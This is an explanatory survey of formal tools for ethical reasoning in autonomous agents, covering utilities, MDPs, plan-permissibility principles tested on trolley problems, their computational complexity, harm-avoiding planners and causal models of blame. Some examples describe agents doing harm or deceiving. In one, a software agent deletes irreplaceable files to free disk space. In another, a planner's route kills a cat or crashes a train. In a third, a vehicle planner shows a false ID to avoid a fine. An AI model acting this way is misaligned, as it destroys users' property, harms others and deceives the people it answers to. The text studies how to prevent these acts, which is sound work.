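# Formal Tools from Search, Probability and Agent Theory for Ethical Reasoning in Autonomous Systems

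## How an artificial agent decides, and where ethics can enter

An agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses actions. Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build agents that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. The field is young, which Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), attribute to where machines now work. Industrial robots could always hurt people, but they were kept in separate spaces that only trained staff entered. Automated pool cleaners shared space with people but were too weak to harm them. Self-driving cars and assisted-living robots work right beside people and are strong enough to injure them.

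Most of the literature starts from the philosopher James Moor's distinction between four kinds of agent, set out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical-impact agent merely has consequences that matter morally, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design. For example, a cash machine hands out the right sum without representing honesty in its program. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor recommends aiming for explicit ethical agents, because full ones might never exist and implicit ones are not enough.

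Nearly everything that follows is about explicit agents, but Dennis and Slavkovik prefer implicit agents wherever they are adequate, because a designer can check their moral choices before deployment. Explicit reasoning is justified only when the environment is too complex or unpredictable to check those choices in advance.

Researchers disagree about where explicit ethical agency begins. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepts that explicit and implicit ethical agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that Moor's distinction requires inspecting the machine's internals, which is difficult for a regulator when the system is opaque. They also deny that maximising a morally loaded number amounts to ethical reasoning, since a machine picking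 the largest entry from a table of utilities is, in their view, no more a utilitarian than a calculator is. Under their own test, a machine is an explicit ethical agent if a theory of ethical action predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory and nobody can guarantee that it will always comply.

On this reading, proving that a cleaning robot will never push a toddler down the stairs (their example) moves the robot back to the implicit kind. That may be a sensible way to divide cases for liability law, where a guaranteed product that fails is defective, but it is awkward for designers, who want the proof. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) uses a looser reading that suits engineering better, in which an agent is explicit if its normative premises are directly in its programming or reasoning process.

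### States, plans and utilities

Suppose the cleaning robot works in a house with a toddler and a staircase. A state is a description of the world at one moment. In Poole and Mackworth's *State Spaces* (2023), part of a standard AI textbook, a state contains everything an agent needs to predict the effects of an action and to tell whether it has reached its goal. For the robot, a state might include its position, its battery level, which rooms are clean and where the child is. An action, such as driving to the landing or switching on the vacuum, turns one state into another. A goal is a test that some states pass, such as whether every room is clean and the robot is back on its charger. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal state. Search finds a plan by working through what each available action would lead to.

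Choosing what to include in an agent's state already settles much of the ethics. In Poole and Mackworth's example of a delivery robot, the states omit whether the parcels are fragile, which treats fragility as irrelevant. If the cleaning robot's state omits the child, no moral principle added later can protect the child, because a plan that crosses the landing is represented the same way whether or not anyone is standing there. Dennis and Slavkovik find that the whole field assumes, mostly implicitly, that the ethical reasoner receives rich and accurate information about the situation.

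Plain search also assumes that the robot knows its state and that every action has one certain effect. When effects are uncertain, the robot needs to know how good or bad each outcome would be, and utility is the number that measures this. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the average over its possible outcomes $o$, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose a clean landing has utility 10, an uncleaned landing 0, and a collision that sends the child down the stairs −1,000. Cleaning then has higher expected utility than waiting whenever the probability of a collision is below 10/1,010, or about 1%. If the fall is a thousand times worse, the robot still cleans at any risk below roughly one in 100,000.

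However large a finite penalty an agent assigns to harming a child, it will still accept some risk to the child for the sake of a clean floor. This follows from continuity, one of the six axioms about preference from which Poole and Mackworth derive utilities in *Foundations of Computational Agents*. Continuity requires that, for any good, middling and bad outcome, the agent finds some gamble between the good and the bad exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. Anyone who wants an absolute prohibition has to give up the axiom or impose the prohibition from outside the theory. The axioms also don't specify what the agent should value. A robot indifferent to children can satisfy all six, so somebody has to choose the utilities. Poole and Mackworth ask whether an autonomous car should use its owner's utilities or society's.

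### Decisions that follow one another

A robot that cleans every day makes a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for arriving in state $s'$ after doing $a$ in $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$, the number the agent receives at each step. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict what comes next (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This assumption matters for ethics because if the robot promised yesterday to stay off the landing, the promise can affect today's decision only if it is part of today's state.

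A plan is too rigid for such a world, because it lists actions without regard to what happens along the way. A policy, written $\pi$, names an action for every state. Its value in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that choosing the policy with the highest expected total is an instance of maximising expected utility. The value $V^*$ of the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

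$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow, using the action that makes this sum largest. Discounting keeps the total reward finite when the steps never end, but it has moral consequences because it gives later harms less weight. With $\gamma=0.8$, a harm ten steps away counts for about a tenth as much as the same harm now.

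Poole and Mackworth's *Decision Processes* gives a two-state example in which a person can party or rest. The same numbers can be used for the robot, which can run at full power or quietly, and the landing, which is either clear or has the child on it. We assume that noise draws the child onto the landing and keeps the child there.

| State | Action | Chance the landing is clear next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
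| Clear | Quiet | 0.95 | 7 |
| Clear | Full power | 0.70 | 10 |
| Child present | Quiet | 0.50 | 0 |
| Child present | Full power | 0.10 | 2 |

Value iteration solves the problem by starting from arbitrary values, here 0 for both states, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. With $\gamma=0.8$, the values for "clear" and "child present" are 10 and 2 after one iteration, 16.08 and 4.8 after two, and eventually converge to 35.71 and 23.81. The best policy is full power when the landing is clear and quiet when the child is present.

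Nothing in the table concerns the child's welfare, so the robot only looks considerate. It goes quiet because noise would keep an obstacle in its way. If the reward for full power beside the child were raised from 2 to 4, the best policy would be full power all the time. In Moor's terms, the original robot at best acts according to ethics, not from it.

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores explicit beliefs about the world, desires (the goals it might pursue) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). As its sensors supply new beliefs, the agent picks a goal, commits to a plan for it and follows that plan until it succeeds, fails or becomes pointless. The agent need not compute a value for every state, and a designer can see which belief and which goal led to an action.

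These models are still in daily use. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, devotes a full part to sequential decision-making, dynamic programming and learning from reward. It also describes a shift towards end-to-end models that learn to map sensor data directly to actions. A robot that uses such a model may have no separate plan or goal to inspect.

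### Moral theories as a programmer meets them

Utilitarianism requires the action that brings about the best total of good over bad for everyone affected. For a programmer, this is already close to the expected-utility formula, which probably helps explain why Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) find in *Computational Machine Ethics* that consequence-based designs are perhaps the most popular in the field. Most of the work is in estimating the values and probabilities. Jeremy, a program from 2005, prompted its user to estimate how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, and how likely that was, and then calculated the totals.

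Deontology judges an action by whether it conforms to duties and prohibitions, regardless of the total good or harm that results. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* reports, from a builder's point of view, that a duty-based robot is much harder to conceive than a consequentialist one. That seems true only of some duties. A list of forbidden actions is easy to program, and deontic logic supplies symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition. Duties that depend on an action's purpose are harder. Kant's ban on treating people merely as means and the doctrine of double effect, which tolerates harm as a side effect but never as a means, both require a program that represents the purpose of each step.

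W. D. Ross held that no absolute moral theory was available and instead proposed a set of prima facie duties, including fidelity, gratitude, justice, non-injury and beneficence. Each duty binds unless a weightier one overrides it in the circumstances. This gives a programmer a convenient list of features to score, but no formula for weighing the duties against each other.

In virtue ethics, the right action is what a person of good character would do. This is hard to codify, and programmers have interpreted it in very different ways. Zhong and colleagues describe one system that permits an action if it follows a course that a human exemplar has taken, and another that gives a vehicle a "character" based on its role, so that an ambulance with a dying patient may run a red light.

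### Four places for ethics in the machinery

After choosing an ethical theory, a designer still has to decide where the robot will apply it. The most obvious place is just before an action. Ethical governors work this way, as separate components that check a proposed action and can veto it. A check can also score the alternatives. Zhong and colleagues describe a home robot that rates each possible response to a food order from −5 to 5 on each of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, adds up the ratings and chooses the response with the highest total. Asimov's laws put human safety strictly above obedience, but adding up the ratings loses that priority because a high rating for obedience can offset a low one for safety.

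Checking each action separately misses wrongs that arise only from a combination of actions. Suppose the cleaning robot shuts the nursery door and then vacuums an empty landing. Each step looks harmless by itself, but in the full plan the robot confines a child to get its work done. Some researchers therefore test entire plans. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel did this in 2020 for several ethical principles, though Zhong and colleagues point out that this method takes the utilities of actions and facts as given.

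Ethics can also go into what the agent maximises, as a term or as a constraint. Zhong and colleagues' survey describes a conversational agent that collects answers from people who are playing a game. Its designers taught it respect by penalising questions asked while the player was busy. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty of this kind. In the altered cleaning example, with a reward of 4 for full power beside the child, a penalty of 1 would bring back the quiet policy, but a higher reward for clean floors could undo this. No reward can outweigh a constraint such as "never full power beside the child", but several constraints together may leave the agent with no permissible policy.

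The remaining place where ethics can enter is deliberation, the way an agent adopts and drops its goals. A BDI robot could have a rule that when it comes to believe the child is near the stairs, it suspends cleaning and adopts the goal of alerting a parent. A veto could not produce this behaviour because it only removes options. Zhong and colleagues describe an extended BDI design from 2011 in which the agent decides whether to adopt a norm (a statement that something is obligatory, permitted or forbidden) and weighs the results of obeying or violating it. The agent then resolves conflicts between the norms it has adopted before it selects its goals and plans.

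### Rules given and rules learned

All four mechanisms need moral content, and there are two basic ways to supply it, which Allen, Smit and Wallach named in 2005. In top-down design, people choose a theory or a set of rules and program the agent to apply it. In bottom-up design, the agent learns to judge new cases from examples of acceptable and unacceptable choices. Top-down systems are easier to inspect and explain, but someone must encode every relevant fact by hand, and Zhong and colleagues find few complete implementations in real-life settings. Bottom-up systems give an answer even in situations nobody foresaw, but it is hard to find out why they gave it, and examples gathered from the public reflect what people approve of, which may not be what is right.

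Hybrid systems try to combine the two approaches. GenEth, which Dennis and Slavkovik describe, starts from Ross's idea of prima facie duties and uses machine learning on the judgements of professional ethicists to work out which duty should prevail when duties conflict. It might learn to accept a loss of privacy for a gain in safety. Because it learns an explicit principle over named duties, GenEth can still report how two options compared on each duty and which preference decided between them.

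## Testing a plan of action against an ethical principle

Checking actions one at a time can let a bad plan through, as with the child shut in the nursery, but it can also block a good one. Suppose a rescue robot has to break a window to reach someone in a burning house, and that the broken window is worth −1 and the rescue +10. Waiting scores 0 and breaking the window scores −1, so a utilitarian check forbids breaking the window and the robot never carries out the rescue.

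In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) turn six ethical principles into formal tests of a whole plan, much as the earlier HERA software did for single actions. They also work out how hard each test is to compute.

### A planning model with outside events

The model describes the world with variables, each with a finite list of possible values. A fact assigns a value to one variable, such as "lever = left", and a state assigns a value to every variable. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take the action, and effects, which may depend on the state. For example, pulling the lever moves it left if it was on the right, and right if it was on the left.

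Lindner and colleagues extend this standard setup with outside events, which happen at fixed times whatever the agent does, provided their preconditions hold. After each of the agent's actions, the model applies any event that is due. If the plan ends before the last scheduled event, the model pads it with empty actions, so a plan can't look harmless just because it stops before the harm occurs.

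They also add a utility function $u$, which gives a number to each of the agent's actions and to each fact. A negative number means morally bad, zero means neutral and a positive number means good. The numbers for actions and facts need not agree. A modeller can give lying −1 even if all its effects are good, because some moral theories judge the act itself. The utility of the final state $s_n$ is the sum over the facts that hold in it:

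$$u(s_n)=\sum_{f\ \text{true in}\ s_n}u(f)$$

Facts that are true during the plan but not at its end don't affect the result of the test. A modeller who cares about temporary pain therefore has to add a variable that records the pain and stays set after the pain ends.

To determine whether a plan caused a harm, the model computes what would have happened if the agent had skipped some of its actions. Removing one action often makes later ones impossible. For example, a robot that never opened a door can't drive through it. Ordinary planning would reject the shortened plan as invalid, so Lindner and colleagues skip any action whose precondition no longer holds and continue with the rest. Outside events still happen on schedule.

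### Six principles

The deontological principle permits a plan if $u(a_i)\ge 0$ for every action $a_i$ in it. Consequences play no part.

The utilitarian principle permits a plan if no reachable state has a higher utility than the plan's final state. This principle is demanding, since a plan that does a lot of good still fails if the agent could have done slightly more.

A plan satisfies the do-no-harm principle only if every bad fact in the final state would still hold no matter which of the plan's actions the agent skipped. This includes skipping several actions at once. If the cleaning robot mops the landing twice and leaves it slippery, the landing would still be slippery if the robot had skipped either pass alone, but not if it had skipped both, so the robot made it slippery. A plan can pass if the agent causes harm and later repairs it, but not if the agent then brings the harm back.

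The Asimovian principle is named after Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot from injuring a human or allowing injury through inaction. A plan satisfies the principle only if every bad fact in its final state would also result from every alternative plan. Any plan that passes this test also passes do-no-harm, because the alternatives include the same plan with some actions skipped.

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits harm as a side effect but forbids it as a means to the agent's goal. A fact is a means to a goal if the plan achieves the goal but would fail to do so if the fact were deleted from the effects of some subset of the actions, with the actions themselves left in the plan. It is again necessary to try different subsets, because deleting the fact from one action at a time, or from all of them at once, can miss a means. If a robot lights a candle and switches on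 a lamp so that someone can see an object, the object stays visible when the light is deleted from only one of those actions. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp as the plan would have left it, but removing one changes its final state.

Lindner and colleagues construct a plan that satisfies do-no-harm but violates do-no-instrumental-harm, so the second principle is not always the more lenient. In their example, an action makes a neutral fact and a harmful fact true. An outside event then makes the harmful fact true regardless, but achieves the goal only if the two facts were both true or both false beforehand. Removing the harmful fact from the action's effects makes the goal fail, so the harm is a means to the goal and the plan violates do-no-instrumental-harm. Skipping the whole action doesn't prevent the harm, so the plan satisfies do-no-harm.

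The doctrine of double effect combines several of these ideas. In Lindner and colleagues' version, a plan is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. No action in the plan is bad in itself.
2. At least one fact in the goal is good.
3. No fact in the goal is bad.
4. No harm in the final state is a means to the goal.
5. The final state has positive total utility.

The second and third conditions represent the agent's intentions, which in this model are the same as the agent's goal. The fifth is a weak form of utilitarianism that requires more good than bad overall but not the best possible result.

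### The switch and the footbridge

Lindner and colleagues test the principles on two versions of the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which diverts it to a side track where it will kill one. In the model, at time 1 the trolley enters whichever track the lever selects, and at time 2 it hits whoever is there, so the bystander has to pull the lever at time 0. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a bridge onto the track, which kills him. If he is still on the bridge at time 1, the trolley kills the five.

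In both cases the goal is for the five to survive. Their survival has utility +5 and their deaths −5, while the one man's survival has utility +1 and his death −1. Acting gives a final utility of 5 − 1 = 4 in both cases, and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4. The actions themselves have different utilities, 0 for pulling the lever and −1 for pushing the man, but these aren't included in the final utility. Many people judge the two cases very differently, so a principle that compares only final utilities can't reproduce their judgement.

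| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing (either case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

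The test for means distinguishes pulling the lever from pushing the man. If pulling the lever diverted the trolley but the man on the side track survived, the five would still live, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge model, deleting the man's death on the track from the effects of the push leaves him on the bridge, and the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means. Double effect forbids the push both for this reason and because the act is bad in itself, and a robot can report both reasons to its user. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) builds an explanation generator on these tests, and *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) uses a simplified version of the same planning model.

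The Asimovian principle permits neither acting nor doing nothing, because it rules out any option that leads to an avoidable harm, even when no option avoids every harm. If the agent acts, one man dies who would otherwise have lived, and if it does nothing, five people die whom it could have saved. The principle doesn't weigh these harms against each other. A robot that used it as a filter would have no permissible option in any forced choice between two harms, so its designer would need a fallback.

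Doing nothing fits the definitions awkwardly. Lindner and colleagues require a plan to reach the goal, and doing nothing doesn't save the five, but they still count it as an alternative. The Asimovian verdict depends on this. If only plans that save the five counted, every alternative to pulling the lever would also kill the man, and the principle would permit the pull. As the last column shows, doing nothing also fails the fifth condition of double effect because its final utility is −4, so on the footbridge the agent may neither push nor refrain. This is odd, because philosophers normally use the doctrine to judge harmful acts, and few would read it as condemning a bystander who declines to push.

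### How hard the tests are

An ethical test is only useful to a robot if it finishes in time. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows, in the worst case, with the size of the input. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) introduces the subject for philosophers. A problem is usually called tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The yes-or-no problems of this kind form the class P. The class NP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", even if finding that evidence may take very long. The class co-NP is defined the same way for a "no". PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every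 other problem in it.

To run the deontological test, the computer reads through the plan once and looks for an action with negative utility, which takes time proportional to the plan's length.

The do-no-harm test is co-NP-complete. It belongs to co-NP because a single counterexample shows that a plan fails. The counterexample consists of a bad fact and a set of actions to skip, and a computer can check it by simulating the plan without those actions and confirming that the harm disappears. To show that the test is as hard as any problem in co-NP, Lindner and colleagues translate a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a plan. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three conditions holds, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

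In the translation, the plan begins with one action for each variable, which sets that variable to true. Skipping the action leaves the variable false, so each choice of skipped actions corresponds to an assignment. The next actions record which clauses hold. Another action removes a harm if all the clauses hold, and the last action puts the harm back. The agent could have avoided the harm only by skipping the last action and choosing an assignment that satisfies the formula. The plan therefore violates do-no-harm exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast test for whether a plan violates the principle would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

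A similar proof works for do-no-instrumental-harm, with deleted effects in place of skipped actions. Double effect is also hard to check because of its fourth condition, the ban on harmful means. The other four conditions, including the ban on bad acts, are quick to check. The fourth takes much longer because a plan with $n$ actions has $2^n$ subsets, and no known method always avoids searching through these subsets or something similar.

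The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are PSPACE-complete because they depend on everything the agent could have done instead of the plan. For the utilitarian test, Lindner and colleagues start with an arbitrary planning problem and add two good facts, each with utility 1. The agent can achieve the first at any time, but the second only after solving the original problem. A plan that achieves only the first fact has utility 1, and it is impermissible exactly when the original problem has a solution, since the agent could then have achieved a utility of 2. Judging even this one-step plan is therefore as hard as planning in general, which was already known to be PSPACE-complete. The Asimovian proof treats failure to reach the original goal as a harm, so doing nothing is impermissible exactly when some plan would reach the goal.

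Stenseke analyses the different problem of finding the best plan when an oracle instantly gives the value of any plan. Choosing the best single action from $n$ takes about $n$ questions to the oracle, and choosing the best plan of at most two actions takes about $n^2$. For plans of up to $n$ different actions, exhaustive search must check $2^n-1$ combinations, and the number grows factorially if order matters. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 ordered plans, which are few enough to check easily. Thirty actions give more than a billion combinations, even ignoring order. Without the oracle, the agent also has to work out the probable effects of its actions. Stenseke notes that calculating probabilities exactly in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain variables depend on each other, is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them.

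Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. That seems right if "perfect" means finding the optimal answer to every possible problem in a practical amount of time. The conclusion applies much less to a robot that has only a dozen available actions, or one that settles for a good plan rather than the optimal one.

The time needed to apply a moral theory depends on how the theory is formalised. Lindner and colleagues found that deontology takes linear time, but their deontologist only has to look up a number already assigned to each action. An agent that had to work out from general duties whether an action was wrong could need far more time. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius report that C. J. Reynolds found in 2005 that consequentialism and deontology both need exponential time in the worst case. They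 describe this as conflicting with Lindner and colleagues' result, but the two analyses may simply formalise deontology differently.

Stenseke and Balkenius's own experiment from 2022 shows how much the design of an algorithm can affect the computation it needs. They simulated ten situations, with consequences worth between −40 and +40 that the agent had to discover by trying actions. One algorithm tried everything and then searched its memory for the best action at each decision. Another did the same but stored each best action it found as a rule. Both achieved the best available results, but the version with rules used about a twentieth of the computation. The environment was tiny and never changed, so the stored rules never went out of date.

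Many claims that a problem needs exponential time relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT does. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), so lower bounds that assumed it are no longer supported. Lindner and colleagues' theorems never used the hypothesis, so their completeness results still stand. Since P versus NP remains open, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time test for do-no-harm exists. Stenseke's count of $2^n-1$ questions also still holds for an oracle with arbitrary values, because the one combination the agent never asked about might be the best. The faster method for 3-SAT does not automatically make plan-checking fast, because translating a plan into a 3-SAT formula requires extra variables for the intermediate states, which can cancel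 the speedup.

### Planners that avoid harm

If a robot judges a finished plan to be forbidden, it has to find another. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tackled this problem in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), 25 years before Lindner and colleagues' paper. They imagine a software agent that is told to bring disk usage below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

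Their remedy is a constraint called `dont-disturb`. If a condition $C$ holds in the initial state $W_0$, it must still hold in the state $W_j$ after every step $j$ of the plan:

$$W_0\models C\ \Rightarrow\ W_j\models C\quad\text{for every } j$$

The agent need not fix violations that were there when it started. A weaker constraint, `restore`, only requires the agent to put things back by the end, for example by recompressing files it had to open. The user's goal overrides `restore` but not `dont-disturb`, so the agent refuses an order it can't carry out safely.

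The planner applies the test whenever it considers adding an action. If an effect might break a `dont-disturb` constraint, the planner has four possible responses. It can disavow the problem if the effect was already true at the start. If the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, it can confront the threat by making sure the condition is false. It can evade the threat by arranging for the constraint to hold anyway. Otherwise it refuses the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

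Suppose the constraint is that every file must remain on disk or be on backup tape, and the planner considers deleting paper.tex. The file exists, so disavowal fails. Deletion always removes it, so there is no condition to confront. But the planner can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first, which makes the deletion safe.

Each check takes time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. This is far faster than Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm test because it compares the plan's states with the starting state, without working out what would have happened if the agent had skipped part of the plan. However, Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the only cause of change and knows everything about the initial state, which rules out cases such as a runaway trolley. Their constraint also allows a harm at the end of the plan if it was there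 at the start, even if the agent had removed it and then brought it back.

Weld and Etzioni left the second half of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot from allowing harm through inaction, largely unsolved. An agent that had to prevent all harm might spend all its time looking for danger instead of doing useful work, and they suspected that users would find its interventions extremely annoying.

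Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, built the do-no-harm test of Lindner and colleagues, from an earlier version of their paper, into a search algorithm. The standard algorithm A* explores partial plans in order of $g+h$, where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ estimates the remaining cost. Benninger adds a moral penalty:

$$f=g+\omega\, g_{\text{moral}}+h$$

Here $g_{\text{moral}}$ is the largest number of current harms that the agent could have avoided by skipping some set of its actions, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty only postpones a partial plan, because a later action might repair the damage. When a plan reaches the goal, the algorithm tests it and rejects it if it is impermissible.

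Benninger tested the method on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes crates onto target squares. In this version the player can also run over a cat or leave a crate on a railway line and cause a train crash. The table compares ordinary A*, which ignores harm, with two of the moral versions. All three used the same estimate $h$ and had a time limit of an hour.

| Puzzle | Steps, ordinary A* | Steps, permissible plan | Seconds, ordinary A* | Seconds, testing only finished plans | Seconds, full penalty throughout |
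|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 | 0.629 | Over 3,600 |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 | 808.73 | Over 3,600 |

Ordinary A* chose plans that killed the cat in three puzzles and crashed the train in the other. The moral versions found harmless routes where they existed, but moral guidance during the search mostly made it slower. Testing only finished plans was quicker because the algorithm first compares each plan with doing nothing, which exposes the harm in most bad plans immediately. Approving a plan can take a long time because the algorithm may have to try every subset of the plan's steps. Puzzle 4 is puzzle 3 with an unavoidable train crash added. The crash puts a bad fact into almost every state, so the algorithm had to check $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, shortened versions of the 22-step plan before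 approving it.

The estimate $h$ was little help because it ignored the cat. After the algorithm rejected a plan that ran the cat over, the search then generated near copies, such as the same plan with a pause just before the cat's death.

Benninger also found that the way an action was written in the model could change the moral verdict. In one puzzle, a crate starts on the railway line, and the player can reach the goal with another crate while the train hits the first one. If the player had skipped the first step, the remaining steps would have pushed the first crate off the line. But the model defined each move as a separate action between two named squares, such as "move from square 2 to square 3". Without the first step, the player was on the wrong square for every later move, so the algorithm skipped those moves too. It therefore missed the harmless alternative and could approve the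 crash. Rewriting the action as "move right" corrected the verdict, but the time needed to translate the model for the planner rose from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds.

The example also raises a doubt about the do-no-harm principle. The player didn't put the crate on the line, and doing nothing would have led to the same crash. The plan fails the do-no-harm test only because one shortened version of it happens to clear the track. In such cases do-no-harm requires rescue, although only the Asimovian principle was supposed to require that.

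### Ranked rules in a planner

A planner can also weigh moral considerations against each other and against its other aims. *Explaining ethical planning using ASP* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2020) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that can take passengers to hospital by a slow side road or a fast toll highway. The vehicle is fined if it shows its own identity card at the toll, but it can avoid the fine by showing a false one. Reaching the hospital is worth 10, using the highway 5, a fine −6 and a lie −2. The side road therefore scores 10, the honest highway route 9 and the dishonest one 13. A planner that uses only these utilities chooses to lie, but if the designer adds a norm that prohibits lying, it chooses the side road.

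Their logic program, however, compares the actions available at each moment by the utility of their immediate effects. Driving to the side road and driving to the toll both score 0, so the program does not rank the side road higher at the start. If the vehicle reaches the toll and may not lie, it can only pay the fine and finish with 9. The planner can identify the best route only by comparing whole plans.

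The same three researchers moved the comparison into the planner in *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021). Their "ethical rules" attach morally significant features to what happens in a plan and rank those features by importance. The researchers showed how to compile the rules into soft goals, which a planner tries to achieve but may give up. The goals are written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, so an ordinary planner can do the search.

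*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) puts Jedwabny's later version of this method into an interactive tool. A language model drafts the rules, and the user then rates the significance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The tool converts the rules into action costs and passes the problem to Fast Downward, a widely used planner. It shows the resulting plan beside the one the planner would produce without ethical rules, so the user can see what difference the rules made.

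Costs add up, like the home robot's ratings on Asimov's laws. For one serious violation to outweigh any number of minor ones, its cost must exceed the total cost of all the minor violations a plan could contain. In *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, Jones and Wray (2024) explicitly separate their agent's hard constraints from its soft ones, which it only has to satisfy well enough. In their simple test domain, how the agent tried to comply with an ethical constraint depended on whether Jones and Wray had framed it in deontological or utilitarian terms.

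### What the modeller still has to supply

All these systems start from a description that already contains somebody's moral judgements. In the footbridge case, two small changes to the description would reverse the verdict of double effect. Lindner and colleagues use a single fact for the man being dead on the track, but a modeller could just as reasonably use two, one for his body being on the track and one for his being dead. Deleting only his death would then leave his body there to stop the trolley, so the death would no longer count as a means. If the modeller also gave pushing a utility of 0, the same as pulling the lever, the plan would meet all five conditions and the robot would be permitted to push. Philosophers have long argued over how closely a harm must be tied to a means before it counts as one, and in the formal test, whoever chooses the variables decides the question.

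The goal must also be specified carefully because it represents the agent's intention. If the bystander's goal is only "lever = left", it contains nothing good, and the principle of double effect forbids pulling the lever even though the five survive.

The modeller also has to decide how much of the world to include. The fifth condition adds up the values of every fact in the final state, including facts the agent can't affect. Including ten people who had already died elsewhere, at −1 each, would lower the total after pulling the lever from 4 to −6 and make the plan impermissible. Including ten healthy strangers, at +1 each, would raise the total for doing nothing from −4 to 6. The definition doesn't compare the plan with what would have happened anyway, which would remove this problem.

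Finally, someone has to specify when each outside event will happen and exactly what each action will do. The model has no probabilities, so the trolley always arrives at the specified time and the man's body always stops it. If the push had only a 60% chance of working, that could not affect the result of any of the six tests.

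## Using causal models to define harm, intention and blame

If someone pushes a man off a bridge to save five people, how much we blame them should depend on whether the push had a 60% or a 95% chance of saving the five, and on whether the man was about to die anyway. Structural causal models can represent both factors. Such a model describes a situation with variables. Exogenous variables represent influences from outside the model and have no equations. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables, and these equations determine the rest once the exogenous variables have values.

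Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use an example with three variables. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy was waiting with his own rock and would have thrown it if she hadn't. Let $S$, $B$ and $X$ equal 1 if Suzy throws, Billy throws and the bottle shatters, and 0 otherwise:

$$B=1-S,\qquad X=\max(S,B)$$

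Suzy throws, so $S=1$, $B=0$ and $X=1$. To find out whether the bottle would have shattered without her throw, we intervene on the model by setting $S$ to 0 and leaving the two equations unchanged. Now $B=1$ and $X=1$, so the bottle would still have shattered.

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, and Billy was ready to break it if she hadn't. Suzy's throw fails the test because the bottle would have broken anyway, and Billy never threw, so under this test neither of them caused the bottle to break. By the same reasoning, a robot would not count as the cause of any harm that another robot stood ready to do.

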